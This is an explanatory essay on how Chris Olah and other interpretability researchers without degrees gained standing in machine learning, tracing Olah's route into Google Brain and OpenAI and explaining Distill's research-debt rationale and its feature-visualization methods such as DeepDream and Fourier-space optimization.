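# How interpretability researchers without degrees gained standing in machine learning, and what the Distill journal contributed

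## What Distill was and how machine learning researchers gain standing

Distill was an online scientific journal about machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following hand-written rules. From 2016 to 2021, it published interactive, heavily illustrated articles, many of them about interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and how. Chris Olah, one of the two founding editors, has no undergraduate degree; the 80,000 Hours podcast titled its interview with him *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. Some of his collaborators also came from outside academic machine learning. Did Olah and these collaborators gain respect in the field through the journal, or would they have had it anyway?

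If the jobs and citations came before the articles, Distill cannot have produced them. Even if they came afterwards, the journal added little if similar work on personal websites did just as well. It also matters whether the results were right, because researchers can admire a striking picture for years before anyone checks what it shows.

### What interpretability researchers study

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice of function turns negative totals into zero, which gives

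*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*),

where the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. The output *a* is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as the inputs of the next.

Engineers set a network's weights through training rather than by hand. They start with random weights, run the network on an example, measure how wrong the output is, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times. An image classifier is a network trained this way on labeled pictures. It takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. Most of the interpretability work in Distill used InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014 that is also called GoogLeNet.

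The engineers can read every weight in the finished network and still not know how it tells a dog from a cat, because the weights are millions of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. They might find that one neuron activates strongly whenever a picture contains a curve, that another responds to dogs' heads, and that the weights between them make the second depend on the first. The property that a neuron (or a combination of neurons) responds to is called a feature. Such claims are harder to score than most in machine learning. Anyone can rank two classifiers by the share of pictures they label correctly, but there was no comparable measure of an explanation's quality, so a newcomer's reputation in this area depended heavily on whether readers found the work convincing.

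Some of the researchers were also motivated by safety, because they thought advanced AI could cause serious harm unless people understood it better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) proposed research on accidents that arise from poorly designed systems. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) presented that paper as a way to ground a speculative debate in real machine learning research.

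### The usual route to respect around 2015

Machine learning researchers at that time usually built a reputation by earning a PhD, then publishing papers at peer-reviewed conferences, collecting citations, and finally taking a post at a university or a well-known company laboratory.

Conferences carry more weight in computing than in most sciences. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American departments and laboratories, advises universities on evaluating computing researchers. Its guide *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) ranks reviewed conferences level with journals or above them, and mentions acceptance rates below 20 percent. NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, was nearly that selective in 2016, when it accepted 568 of 2,425 submissions, or about 23 percent (Shah, Tabibian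 and colleagues, 2017, *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*).

Degrees formally played no part in those decisions, because the reviewers did not know who had written the papers. They scored each paper separately for technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. A superb explanation of somebody else's result could score well on clarity but would still score low on novelty.

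When the conference recruited reviewers, the organizers asked each area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, to suggest at least 30 people with completed PhDs. Shah and colleagues note that not every chair followed this request, and their table lists 255 PhD students among the 2,057 invited reviewers. A second pool was easier to enter because anyone who had submitted a paper as an author could volunteer, and 827 students reviewed that way. The table groups reviewers as faculty and senior researchers, postdocs and junior researchers, or PhD students, so it does not show how many had no doctorate and were not working toward one.

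Universities relied on the same publication record when hiring. In autumn 2013, a committee of the Computing Research Association interviewed more than 75 heads of academic and industrial units. Its *CRA Best Practices Memo on Evaluating Scholarship in Hiring, Tenure, and Promotion* then advised departments to judge job candidates by their best one or two publications, together with letters of recommendation and a research statement. The committee wanted quality to count for more than quantity, which suggests that many departments were counting papers.

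Company laboratories had more freedom. In October 2015 Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, opened a 12-month training program for aspiring researchers. Dean and Phillips (2017) described it in *Google Brain Residency Program* as a way to jumpstart a research career. Google Brain asked applicants for a degree "or equivalent practical experience" in a technical field, so at least one famous laboratory had stated in writing that it would accept experience in place of a degree. The program was small, with 27 members in its first class, according to Google Research's *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (2018).

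The signs of a researcher's standing, or respect within the field, are being hired, being cited, having others build on the work, and being asked to judge other people's work. These signs follow the criteria that computing departments use. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) treats the impact of a person's ideas on the field as the basis of achievement, and discusses citations, the number of people who use a researcher's software, letters from outside experts, and service on the committees that select conference papers as evidence of it. That guidance came out after Distill had stopped, but an older memo from the Computing Research Association described impact in much the same terms. In the memo, a contribution has impact when other researchers use it directly, build something new on it, or change the questions they ask because of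 it.

Each sign can mislead. A laboratory may hire someone for skills other than research, and a citation may be critical. Many people may download a program that, as Amato and colleagues warn, makes no significant intellectual contribution. Reviewing was open to volunteers at NIPS in 2016, so it counts for more when the reviewer was invited. Building on someone's work is probably the strongest sign of the four, because the second researcher will have wasted time if the first result was wrong.

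### The journal

Some accounts date Distill's founding to 2016 and others to 2017, because it published articles before its public launch. Its first article, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016), is dated September 8, 2016, and ML Anthology's *Distill 2016* lists three more from that year. The public launch came on March 20, 2017, after what Distill's editors (2018) called several months of informal operation. The editors numbered the first issue 9 to match the month of September, as they explain in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians*.

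The first article, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained four extensions of recurrent neural networks that other researchers had recently invented. Recurrent networks process a sequence, such as a sentence, one step at a time, and the article traced all four extensions to a shared trick called attention. One of them, the Neural Turing Machine, adds a memory to the network. An ordinary program reads one memory location at a time, but training works by small adjustments, and switching from one address to another can't be done in small steps. The Neural Turing Machine instead reads every location at once, some more strongly than others, so training can adjust the strengths gradually. The article explained this mostly through diagrams, including an interactive one that let readers follow the attention as it moved across the memory.

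Three announcements marked the launch of Distill. Carter and Olah (2017), then a software engineer and a research scientist at Google Brain, presented the journal as an independent organization they were starting in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and others. OpenAI and DeepMind were already prominent AI laboratories, and YC Research was the research arm of the startup investor Y Combinator. Nielsen (2017), a research fellow at YC Research, sat on the journal's steering committee, as did Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017).

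Distill also offered a prize for clear explanations, with an initial fund of $125,000. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 under its program on risks from advanced AI, according to its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*. The other donors were Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain. Open Philanthropy thought clearer explanations might eventually make machine learning more interpretable, but said this had not been a major consideration. By August 2018 the prize had received 59 submissions, and the editors had not yet awarded it.

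Having these backers from its first day could help Distill give standing to the researchers it published, but its founders must already have had some standing to recruit such backers. This makes it harder to tell how much standing came from the journal itself.

Distill published its articles as web pages rather than PDFs. Nielsen's ideal was a document in which readers could change a working model, test a hypothesis and see the result at once. Several articles came close to that by linking to notebooks, pages of code that anyone could run in a browser to reproduce a diagram or begin a new experiment. By August 2018, more than 6,000 people had opened one, about 3 percent of those who viewed the articles with notebooks. Distill's editors warned in their instructions for authors that an article often took more than 100 hours of work.

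Distill always published on other subjects besides interpretability, with articles explaining Gaussian processes (a statistical method for fitting curves), momentum (a way to speed up training) and neural networks for graphs. The interpretability researchers' reputation rests largely on work that also appeared there, including *Feature Visualization*, *Activation Atlas* and the *Circuits* series, which examined what researchers could learn by reverse engineering a single network in great detail.

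In July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break that they said might become indefinite, and it did.

### Research debt and the "adapter"

The founders' case for a journal began with research debt, the extra work that accumulates in a field because of poor explanations and undigested ideas. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compare reaching the front of a field to climbing a mountain that grows because everyone who reaches the top adds a few stones. They think tutorials, reviews and better notation could serve as stairs and spare researchers most of the climb, which people treat as a rite of passage. The term "research debt" comes from programmers' "technical debt", where hasty code saves time now but creates more work later.

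A footnote to the essay gives a rough calculation. If *N* researchers all follow one another's work, each spends effort *a* explaining their own ideas and effort *b* understanding each colleague. Each person's total effort is then roughly *a* + *bN*, and *bN* dominates as the group grows. In a group of 100, if everyone spends ten more hours on writing and thereby saves each reader one hour, each member loses ten hours and gains 99. This assumes that everybody reads everybody, which no real field does, but the extra writing saves time overall with as few as eleven readers. Olah and Carter argue that without this extra work, keeping up takes too much effort, people retreat into narrower specialties, and the field fragments.

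Olah and Carter thought so few researchers did this work mainly because they lacked support. Someone who wanted to be a "research distiller" had no career path, few role models and nowhere to train, and the underlying problem was that people didn't see such work as a real contribution to research. Olah and Carter also considered whether researchers gain by making their results look difficult, or dislike explaining, but rejected both as the main reason. They based these conclusions on their own experience of colleagues, not on a survey.

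Olah (2017) gave a more personal account on his blog on the day of the launch. His explanatory work had often felt "illegitimate" to him, and the idea of research debt was his response to that feeling. Greydanus (2020) agreed with the argument in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, complaining that the rush to publish had left the field with many papers that were badly written, soon outdated or wrong, and admiring Distill for collecting the ideas that mattered. Greydanus had just published an article there with Olah, though, and so was not an independent observer. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), a more distant source, later praised the journal as an example of a tool for decoding technical research.

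Distill tried to make explanations count as academic work. On the journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the editors objected that people who made interactive work often got no credit unless they also wrote a conventional "proxy" paper, which doubled the effort. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), they described the journal as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing. An author could submit something unusual, such as a visualization, and get back a peer-reviewed article that a hiring committee could recognize, with a permanent identifier and a Google Scholar entry that tracked its citations. The editors also rejected anything substantially similar to work published elsewhere, because they feared readers would take the Distill article for a blog post accompanying the real paper.

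If the theory was right, publishing an article in Distill should have earned its authors credit that posting it on a personal website would not. By 2021 the editors no longer believed this. Olah's own career had never fit the theory well. Before the launch, the articles on his blog had been opened more than two million times, university courses were using some of them, and he already had a research post at Google Brain. In his launch-day post, he acknowledged that there were excellent jobs for people who became very good at explaining research, but said that the ways into them were unofficial and invisible from outside, which made the attempt a big gamble. The journal was meant to improve the odds for those who came after him.

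## Career histories: entering Google Brain and OpenAI without a degree

Olah was working at Google Brain before Distill existed, so the journal can't be how he got in. He gave the fullest account of his route in a 2021 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He was recalling events from up to eleven years earlier, and some published dates conflict, but the order of the steps is fairly clear.

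### Leaving university

As a high school student in Toronto, Olah became heavily involved in HackLab, a community technology space. Around the time of the city's G20 summit in June 2010, another HackLab member was doing security research that included recording where temporary cameras went up. Police raided the man's house, found a hobby chemistry and electronics lab, and decided he was making bombs. One officer, who had served in Afghanistan, mistook his chemicals for explosives.

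Olah didn't know the man well but felt that somebody should stand by him. Olah was in his first year studying mathematics at the University of Toronto and had more free time than most of the man's other supporters, so he went to the bail hearings and took notes. The man spent a year under house arrest, and Olah then took a year off university to attend the trial full time. The court cleared the man of all charges.

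Olah doubts that he helped much. He thinks his most useful contribution was transcribing a police interrogation and putting it on YouTube, so that the defense lawyers could click a line of the transcript to jump to that moment in the video. He made this interactive transcript several years before Distill.

In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin says Olah dropped out in 2009, which can't be right if the events that led him to leave began at a summit in 2010. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Who is Chris Olah?*, reports that he left about a year into his studies and won a fellowship a year later, in 2012. He would therefore have left in 2011, which fits Olah's own account, where the summit came first, then his first year, then the trial.

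During long lulls in the court case, Olah designed 3D printers and worked with a friend on a startup that made open-source software for designing printable objects. He then applied for the Thiel Fellowship, a program created by the investor Peter Thiel that pays people under 20 to pursue their own projects instead of going to university. It gave him $100,000 and two years to work on whatever he liked. He told people he could still go back to university afterwards.

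Olah thinks the endorsement helped him more than the money did. The adults in his life had not supported his plans, but they "totally came around" once an outside program had backed him with $100,000.

### Nielsen, Bengio and Dean

After about a year of the fellowship, Olah switched from 3D printers to machine learning. His main collaborator on the printers had dropped out. Olah had also described the project over dinner to Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, who told him that it didn't seem valuable but would be a good way to develop skills. Olah was annoyed at the time but later grateful.

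Olah came to machine learning not through Karnofsky but through Michael Nielsen, whom he knew in Toronto and who was writing a textbook on neural networks. Olah attended a series of seminars that Nielsen ran to practice the material. He entered the field just as it was about to grow quickly. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto, which Olah had just left, had shown that a large neural network could beat other image classifiers by a wide margin.

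Olah says Nielsen basically treated him like one of his own graduate students for six months or a year. Elsewhere in the interview, Olah says mentors are so valuable because they can rate a list of possible problems from one to ten, which gives researchers a rough idea straight away of which ones are good choices. Researchers normally find this out only after they finish a project. Olah thinks people learn practical technique in a similar way, by programming side by side with someone who already has it.

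Olah then began writing to laboratories, asking to visit. When Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher in Montreal, put out a call for PhD students, Olah spent about a week on a single email to him. *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体* (Jay, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, dates this to 2013 and reports that Bengio looked for a way to admit him to graduate study without a bachelor's degree. Olah's application succeeded, but he decided not to go. Bengio had judged him ready for doctoral work, and Olah could have taken a fairly normal academic route.

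He visited research groups instead and gave talks about his own results, which he calls "very modestly interesting". After one of these talks, at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship.

Dean gave his account in November 2026, in a comment that Jay reproduces in Chinese. Fore (2026) reported in *Ex-Google chief scientist tells Gen Z the trick is not to master* that Dean had left Google that August after 27 years, so he was no longer speaking for the company. Dean remembers telling the internship staff that he wanted Olah. When they asked which school Olah attended, Dean had to explain that Olah wasn't a student and held a fellowship for leaving university. The staff then asked whether Olah could at least work legally in Mountain View. Dean said not yet, and supposed that they would have to find him a non-student visa.

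Dean told this as a joke more than a decade later, so the wording may not be exact. Still, it helps explain what a missing degree meant in practice. Nobody in the anecdote doubts that Olah can do research, but the internship program was meant for students. Dean was senior enough to treat that requirement as paperwork, while an unknown applicant would probably have failed at the first question.

Getting a visa was harder, because Google couldn't waive immigration law. Olah says that almost every US visa requires an undergraduate degree. In 2021 he held a visa for people "of extraordinary ability", which doesn't require a degree, but applicants must prove that they have won acclaim in their field. Someone without a degree may therefore need a reputation before they can take the job that would normally give them that reputation. Olah had already run into the visa problem during his fellowship,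 when he had to live in Canada and could only visit the other fellows in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### From intern to research scientist

Google Brain had about 30 people when Olah arrived. Google kept extending his internship until it had lasted two years. The other interns were PhD students and much older, and several of his colleagues had children his age. He worked on generative models and contributed a little to TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, but spent most of his time trying to understand what happened inside neural networks and writing blog posts about machine learning.

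In 2015 Olah was second author of the article that introduced DeepDream, a way of making a network exaggerate whatever it detects in a picture. The hallucinatory images spread across the internet. He remembers the excitement lasting a month or two, and best recalls the email from psychologists who wanted to collaborate. He doesn't think the attention did much for the research, because he and his colleagues didn't yet understand what they had found.

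After Olah became a full-time employee, PhD students would call him "Dr. Olah" and ask to be his interns, which disappointed him because he had hoped to make friends his own age. Their use of "Dr." also means that many of the people who respected him assumed he had a PhD, so they never had to overlook his lack of one. A university once encouraged him to apply for a professorship, which surprised him even more.

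Accounts disagree about when Olah joined Google Brain. Quiroz-Gutierrez says he joined in 2015 and spent three years there, while Wiblin says four years in his introduction. *Interpretability and Safety*, a seminar notice from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) written shortly before Olah moved to OpenAI in October 2018, lists five. Olah himself guessed five or six. Six years would put him at Google in 2012, when he was still building 3D printers. If he spent a year on the printers and up to a year with Nielsen before visiting laboratories, he most likely joined in 2014.

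Distill had nothing to do with Dean's decision to bring him in, because every possible date for his arrival is at least several months before September 2016, when Distill published its first article. It might conceivably have helped with his promotion. An internship that started in 2014 and ran for two years would have ended in 2016, around the time Distill began publishing, and he was a research scientist by its public launch in March 2017.

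If anything, Olah's contacts helped Distill. He had met Nielsen, Dean and Karnofsky by the time he started at Google. The first two were among Distill's early backers, as was Karnofsky's employer, Open Philanthropy.

### The move to OpenAI

The journal may have mattered more in 2018. By then, according to MIT CSAIL, Olah was best known for DeepDream, Distill and his blog. Quiroz-Gutierrez singles out *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Distill published that year, and says that Olah's work eventually attracted OpenAI's attention.

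Olah says that after a few years at Google, he had an unusual idea of how to do interpretability research. He wanted to build a group around it and have the group publish its work while it was still in progress. He discussed this at length with his manager and Dean. Both were supportive, but all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. He went to OpenAI and founded the Clarity team there.

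OpenAI also had ties to Olah through Distill, which it had supported since the journal's launch, and through Dario Amodei. Amodei had been Olah's friend since at least 2013 and wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with him and others. By Jay's account, he had moved to OpenAI in the summer of 2016. Distill could easily have strengthened the case for giving Olah his own team, but it's hard to say how much, since he would have been a strong candidate on his other work and had friends at the company. He led the team until December 2020, when he left with several colleagues to start the AI company Anthropic.

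### Olah's colleagues and their degrees

Having no degree is much rarer in research than having no PhD, though people sometimes confuse the two when they talk about outsiders in AI. Olah has neither an undergraduate degree nor a PhD. When Wiblin asked Olah about his case, Olah said he wasn't unique and named Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher known for the early GPT language models. Olah thought Radford had no PhD and wasn't sure whether he had an undergraduate degree. This colleague's impression supports only the weaker claim that a person could reach the top of a leading laboratory without a doctorate.

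It is harder to tell whether several other people who worked on Distill or wrote for it had degrees. Nick Cammarata worked with Olah at OpenAI on the *Circuits* articles and has since joined Goodfire, an interpretability startup. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the two companies were discussing an acquisition or partnership. That is good evidence of his standing today, but it doesn't show what he studied or where. Shan Carter, the other founding editor, was a software engineer at Google Brain in 2017, a job that doesn't establish whether he had a degree. Ludwig Schubert, Sam Greydanus and Reiichiro Nakano also published in Distill, but that isn't evidence that their education was unconventional.

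Unlike Olah, Amodei had a conventional scientific training. He earned a PhD in physics at Princeton, in the graduate class of 2011, according to The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026). His doctorate was not in machine learning, but it gave him the long research training that Olah skipped. The other interns at Google Brain were working toward doctorates. Olah joined highly credentialed people who were willing to accept him, rather than winning acceptance as part of a group of outsiders.

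### Why Olah succeeded

Olah's own explanation is that he both understood machine learning and could draw, which was an unusual combination. He wasn't exceptional at either, but he thinks that for a while he may have been the best person in the world at the two together.

Olah describes this with an idea from economics, the Pareto frontier. On a chart of everyone's machine learning knowledge and drawing ability, a person is on the frontier if nobody else is better at both. The most knowledgeable researcher and the best artist are on it, but people who are merely good at each skill can be on it too. They also face less competition, because there are more combinations of skills than individual skills. Twenty skills make 190 possible pairs, and universities train people for only a few of them. Most pairs are useless, and Olah says choosing well takes some taste.

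Wiblin objected that people who combine fields often please neither side. For example, the philosophy and economics departments may each think a philosopher of economics belongs in the other. Olah answered that he used drawing to make something machine learning researchers wanted and could judge by their own standards, so his work wasn't interdisciplinary in that sense.

This seems right about Olah's later reputation, but it explains less about how he got in. Bengio accepted him as a student, and Dean offered him an internship after a talk about research. The earliest illustrated post that Jay lists, on neural networks and topology, dates from April 2014, after the email to Bengio. Olah may also have drawn good diagrams in his talks, but he doesn't mention them in this part of his story.

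The people who vouched for Olah probably mattered more at that stage. A degree lets people trust someone they have never worked with. Without one, Olah needed people who had seen his work and would say it was good, and he found them at almost every step. The Thiel Fellowship reassured his family, Nielsen taught him, and Dean dealt with Google's internship staff. Wiblin suggested that the fellowship had substituted for a university credential. Olah agreed that this was partly true, and added that people are frightened when someone they care about does something untraditional.

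Olah's case doesn't show that a sponsor can replace a degree, because sponsors don't choose people at random. Dean presumably offered the internship because the talk was good, and Olah might have found another way in without him. It is therefore unclear how much Dean's endorsement helped Olah beyond the ability that earned it.

Olah says that machine learning was also easier to enter then because it was much smaller and growing very rapidly relative to its size. A senior person in a group of 30 could take on an unusual intern without asking many others. Interpretability was even smaller. Olah remembers very few people thinking about it, among them Matthew Zeiler, who more or less stopped, and Alex Mordvintsev, who discovered the early DeepDream results. *Research Debt* compares learning a field to climbing a mountain, and in interpretability the climb was still short enough for a newcomer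 to reach the research frontier within a year or two.

Olah says he chose such problems on purpose. He compares research to investing, where you can buy what everybody already values or try to beat the market by finding something undervalued. He believed that people could really understand neural networks if they put in enough effort, and most researchers weren't making that bet. Google's residency program, a formal version of what Dean had arranged for him, opened when Olah had probably been there for about a year.

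Olah was lucky too, as he says several times in the 80,000 Hours interview. He might well have stayed at university if the police had not mistaken a hobbyist's chemicals for explosives. He also happened to know Nielsen, who was preparing a textbook on neural networks just as interest in them was surging.

Olah seems to have got into Google Brain mainly because he had sponsors and the field was small. His drawing and writing better explain why so many people knew his name a few years later. Ability also mattered, since Bengio and Dean had no reason to bother with someone who couldn't do the work, but there were surely other able 20-year-olds who never got to give a talk at Google.

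### The version that spread in November 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. At the offering price of $83 a share, each of its seven co-founders was worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. A post about Olah then spread on X. According to Jay, the post's moral was that Olah had no degrees and owed everything to an excellent blog. Dean shared the post and congratulated his former intern. In the comments, he told the story of the internship staff.

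The post leaves out most of what happened between the blog and the fortune. Olah had the fellowship money before he took up machine learning. Nielsen then taught him for months, and he was offered a PhD place, gave a series of talks and gained a powerful supporter at Google. His most famous post, *Understanding LSTM Networks*, came out in August 2015, after he had joined Google by Jay's chronology, so it can't have got him the job. The headline of Jay's article treats the blog as a $20 billion media business, but Jay covers many of these steps and argues that the blog was only a tool for Olah's real interest in understanding neural networks.

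The blog may still have helped. Someone at Google could have read the topology post, which Olah published in the spring of 2014, probably not long before or after his talk there. By 2017 his posts had reached a very large audience, and they were a good reason to trust him with a new journal. But a handful of people seem to have decided that Olah was worth teaching and hiring before the blog made him widely known.

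The $20 billion figure is a poor measure of Olah's standing as a researcher. Quiroz-Gutierrez put his wealth at just under $8 billion in June 2026. It more than doubled in five months because investors valued Anthropic more highly, and all seven founders were worth about the same regardless of what they had published. Olah's website describes him as a co-founder of Anthropic and Distill who used to lead interpretability research at OpenAI.

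### His advice to people who want to follow him

Olah says the question he gets most often by email may be whether to go to university. According to Jay's summary of his 2020 blog essay, *Do I Need to Go to University?*, Olah acknowledges some success as a researcher without a degree but credits much of it to luck and to help from people like Nielsen and Dean. He was blunter in the interview, saying that almost everyone who emails him should go to university.

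His main reason is that working alone takes a lot of self-discipline, and people often have less of it than they expect when no one is setting deadlines. He suggests that someone who has already completed a large personal project out of pure motivation, and who can afford to support themselves, is likely to do well with a year or more away from university. Others will find it much harder. Many of the people he saw thrive in the Thiel Fellowship had done such projects, and some had finished an undergraduate degree before they turned 20, so even their success is imperfect evidence of how people do without a degree.

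He also warns about drawbacks he underestimated. Besides the visa trouble, he missed out on the easy friendships and relationships that young people find at university. He doesn't extend his advice to every profession, and said he would be nervous about seeing a doctor without a medical degree.

He is more neutral about doctorates. He tells people in machine learning to compare particular research groups, whether in a company or a university, and to go wherever they will learn most and do the best research. He says this will quite often be a PhD program, because it offers more mentorship. This fits his own history, since Nielsen and then two years as an intern gave him much of what a PhD student gets.

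Olah's career shows that a person without any degree could enter a leading AI laboratory around 2014 and end up running a research team at another, but not how likely that was. Suppose that five people managed it. The chance of success was one in four if 20 people tried and one in a thousand if 5,000 did, but podcast hosts would interview the same five people in both cases. Those who failed don't get interviewed, and most of them probably went back to university or found different work. The people who wrote to Olah would make a much better sample, particularly those who ignored his advice and then spent a week on an email that got no reply.

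## The articles' own experiments, 2017 to 2019: picturing what a network detects

Dean and Nielsen knew Olah personally, but most machine learning researchers could judge him only by his published work. Between 2017 and 2019, he and his collaborators published three Distill articles that turned the numbers inside InceptionV1 into pictures. The pictures were striking, but it was hard to tell whether they showed what the network was doing.

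### DeepDream

The work began in 2015 with DeepDream, when Olah was still an intern. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with an image of random noise and gradually adjusted it to raise a classifier's score for "banana". This worked badly until they also required the image to share some statistical properties of natural photographs, such as correlation between neighboring pixels.

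When Mordvintsev and colleagues used a network to generate pictures of dumbbells, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The network had apparently learned that the arm was part of the object, perhaps because its training images never showed a dumbbell without one. The researchers thought pictures like these could help engineers notice such mistakes in training.

To make the famous hallucinatory images, they chose a layer instead of a category and strengthened whatever that layer already responded to in a photograph. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, the first change made it look more like one, so the layer responded more strongly on the next round. After many rounds, a detailed bird appeared in the sky. Animals appeared throughout the images because the network had trained mostly on pictures of animals.

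Two weeks later the three released their code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015). Users could supply a photograph and choose the layer, the number of rounds and how far to zoom in. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote in a Google blog post that the code grew into "a small art movement".

In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah compares DeepDream to an early moment in the history of the microscope, when somebody must have held up a distorted piece of glass and noticed that parts of the view looked larger. He makes the comparison to show how little he and his colleagues understood at that point. A DeepDream image mixes the responses of all the neurons in a layer, so it can't show what any one of them does. Mordvintsev and colleagues were more hopeful in 2015, when they wrote that the method gave a "qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer had become, and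 that their techniques helped to explain how networks classify images, improve the networks' design and check what the networks had learned.

### Feature visualization, one step at a time

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied the method to individual neurons. An image built from scratch should contain mostly what raises a neuron's activation. A more obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to search a large collection of photographs for those that activate it most, but photographs contain many things at once. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on grass, it might be responding to the dogs or to the grass.

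The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) states the problem as finding

*x̂* = arg maxₓ *a*(*x*),

where *x* is an image, *a*(*x*) is the chosen neuron's activation for that image, and "arg max" means the image that makes the activation largest. In practice researchers need some constraint on the image. One way to impose it is to subtract a penalty:

*x̂* = arg maxₓ [*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)],

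where *R*(*x*) measures how unnatural the image is and *λ* sets how much that matters.

There are far too many possible images to try them all, so the computer improves one image step by step. Suppose an image has three pixels in a row, with brightnesses (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), and a neuron has weights (−1, 2, −1) and no constant. Its activation is −0.4 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.3. The gradient lists how fast the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter, and for this neuron it equals the weights, (−1, 2, −1). The computer adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image. If the multiple is 0.05, the new image is (0.35, 0.60, 0.25) and the activation is −0.35 + 1.20 − 0.25 = 0.6, twice what it was. After a few more steps, the middle pixel is bright and its neighbors are dark, which shows that the neuron detects a thin bright line.

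Training works in much the same way, except that the computer adjusts the weights instead of the image. The computer has to work backward through all the earlier layers to find out how each pixel affects the activation of a neuron deep inside InceptionV1, but standard machine learning software does this automatically.

A researcher can also maximize something other than a single neuron. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same detectors at every position in the image. The copies of one detector form a channel, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their pictures by maximizing a whole channel. The DeepDream method maximizes the sum of the squared activations of an entire layer.

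Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could also aim for one of the classifier's output categories. They got better pictures by maximizing a category's raw score than by maximizing its probability, which the network calculates from the raw scores of all the categories. The standard explanation is that lowering the other categories' scores also raises the probability. Suppose there are only two categories, with scores of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73 percent. If the cat score falls to 0, the probability of "dog" rises to 88 percent, although the image looks no more like a dog. But they thought the probability might simply be harder to optimize, and didn't settle which explanation was right.

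### Why the first pictures are noise

Without constraints, the method produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly. These images seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. What the neuron detects often appears faintly if the optimization runs long enough, but the patterns still dominate the image.

*Feature Visualization* offers only a partial explanation. Some layers of InceptionV1 skip pixels to save computation. A detector three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall inside two of these windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall inside only one. When the computer works backward through this layer, pixels 3 and 5 collect contributions from both windows and tend to change more than their neighbors. In two dimensions the result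 is a checkerboard, and each additional layer of this kind adds another. Olah and two colleagues had already written about checkerboard patterns in generated images in one of Distill's first articles.

Researchers had tried many remedies before 2017, including penalizing differences between neighboring pixels. In the three-pixel example, let *R* be the sum of the squared differences between neighbors and let *λ* be 1. The image then stops changing once the middle pixel is 0.5 brighter than the pixels beside it, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the activation. The penalty suppresses noise, but it also weakens the bright line that the neuron detects. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback, which researchers could reduce with a filter that smooths flat areas and preserves edges.

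Another remedy was to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step. A fine noise pattern usually has to line up with the network's grid, so a shift of a few pixels ruins its effect but leaves a curve intact. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

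The most realistic pictures came from adding a second network that had learned what photographs look like. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly avoided this because it kept them from telling whether a detail came from the network under study or from the added one. A dog's eye in the picture might be there only because dogs in photographs have eyes. Real photographs are the extreme case, since they are perfectly realistic but show what the network responds to along with things that just happen to appear beside it.

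Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's own main contribution was to change the coordinates in which the image is optimized. Any image is a sum of waves, some slow (broad patches of light and dark) and some fast (fine texture), and the Fourier transform calculates how strong each wave is. They optimized these strengths instead of the pixels. Because slow waves are much stronger in natural photographs, they also rescaled the strengths so that a typical photograph would have equal energy at every frequency.

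Suppose a slow wave is typically ten times as strong as a fast one. One unit on the slow wave's rescaled dial then changes the image ten times as much. This also makes the slope along that dial ten times as steep, so a plain gradient step turns it ten times as far. Together, these two effects make the slow wave change 100 times as much as the fast one for the same original slope. Fast waves can still build up if the gradient keeps increasing them, but broad shapes appear first. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made a similar adjustment for colors, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together.

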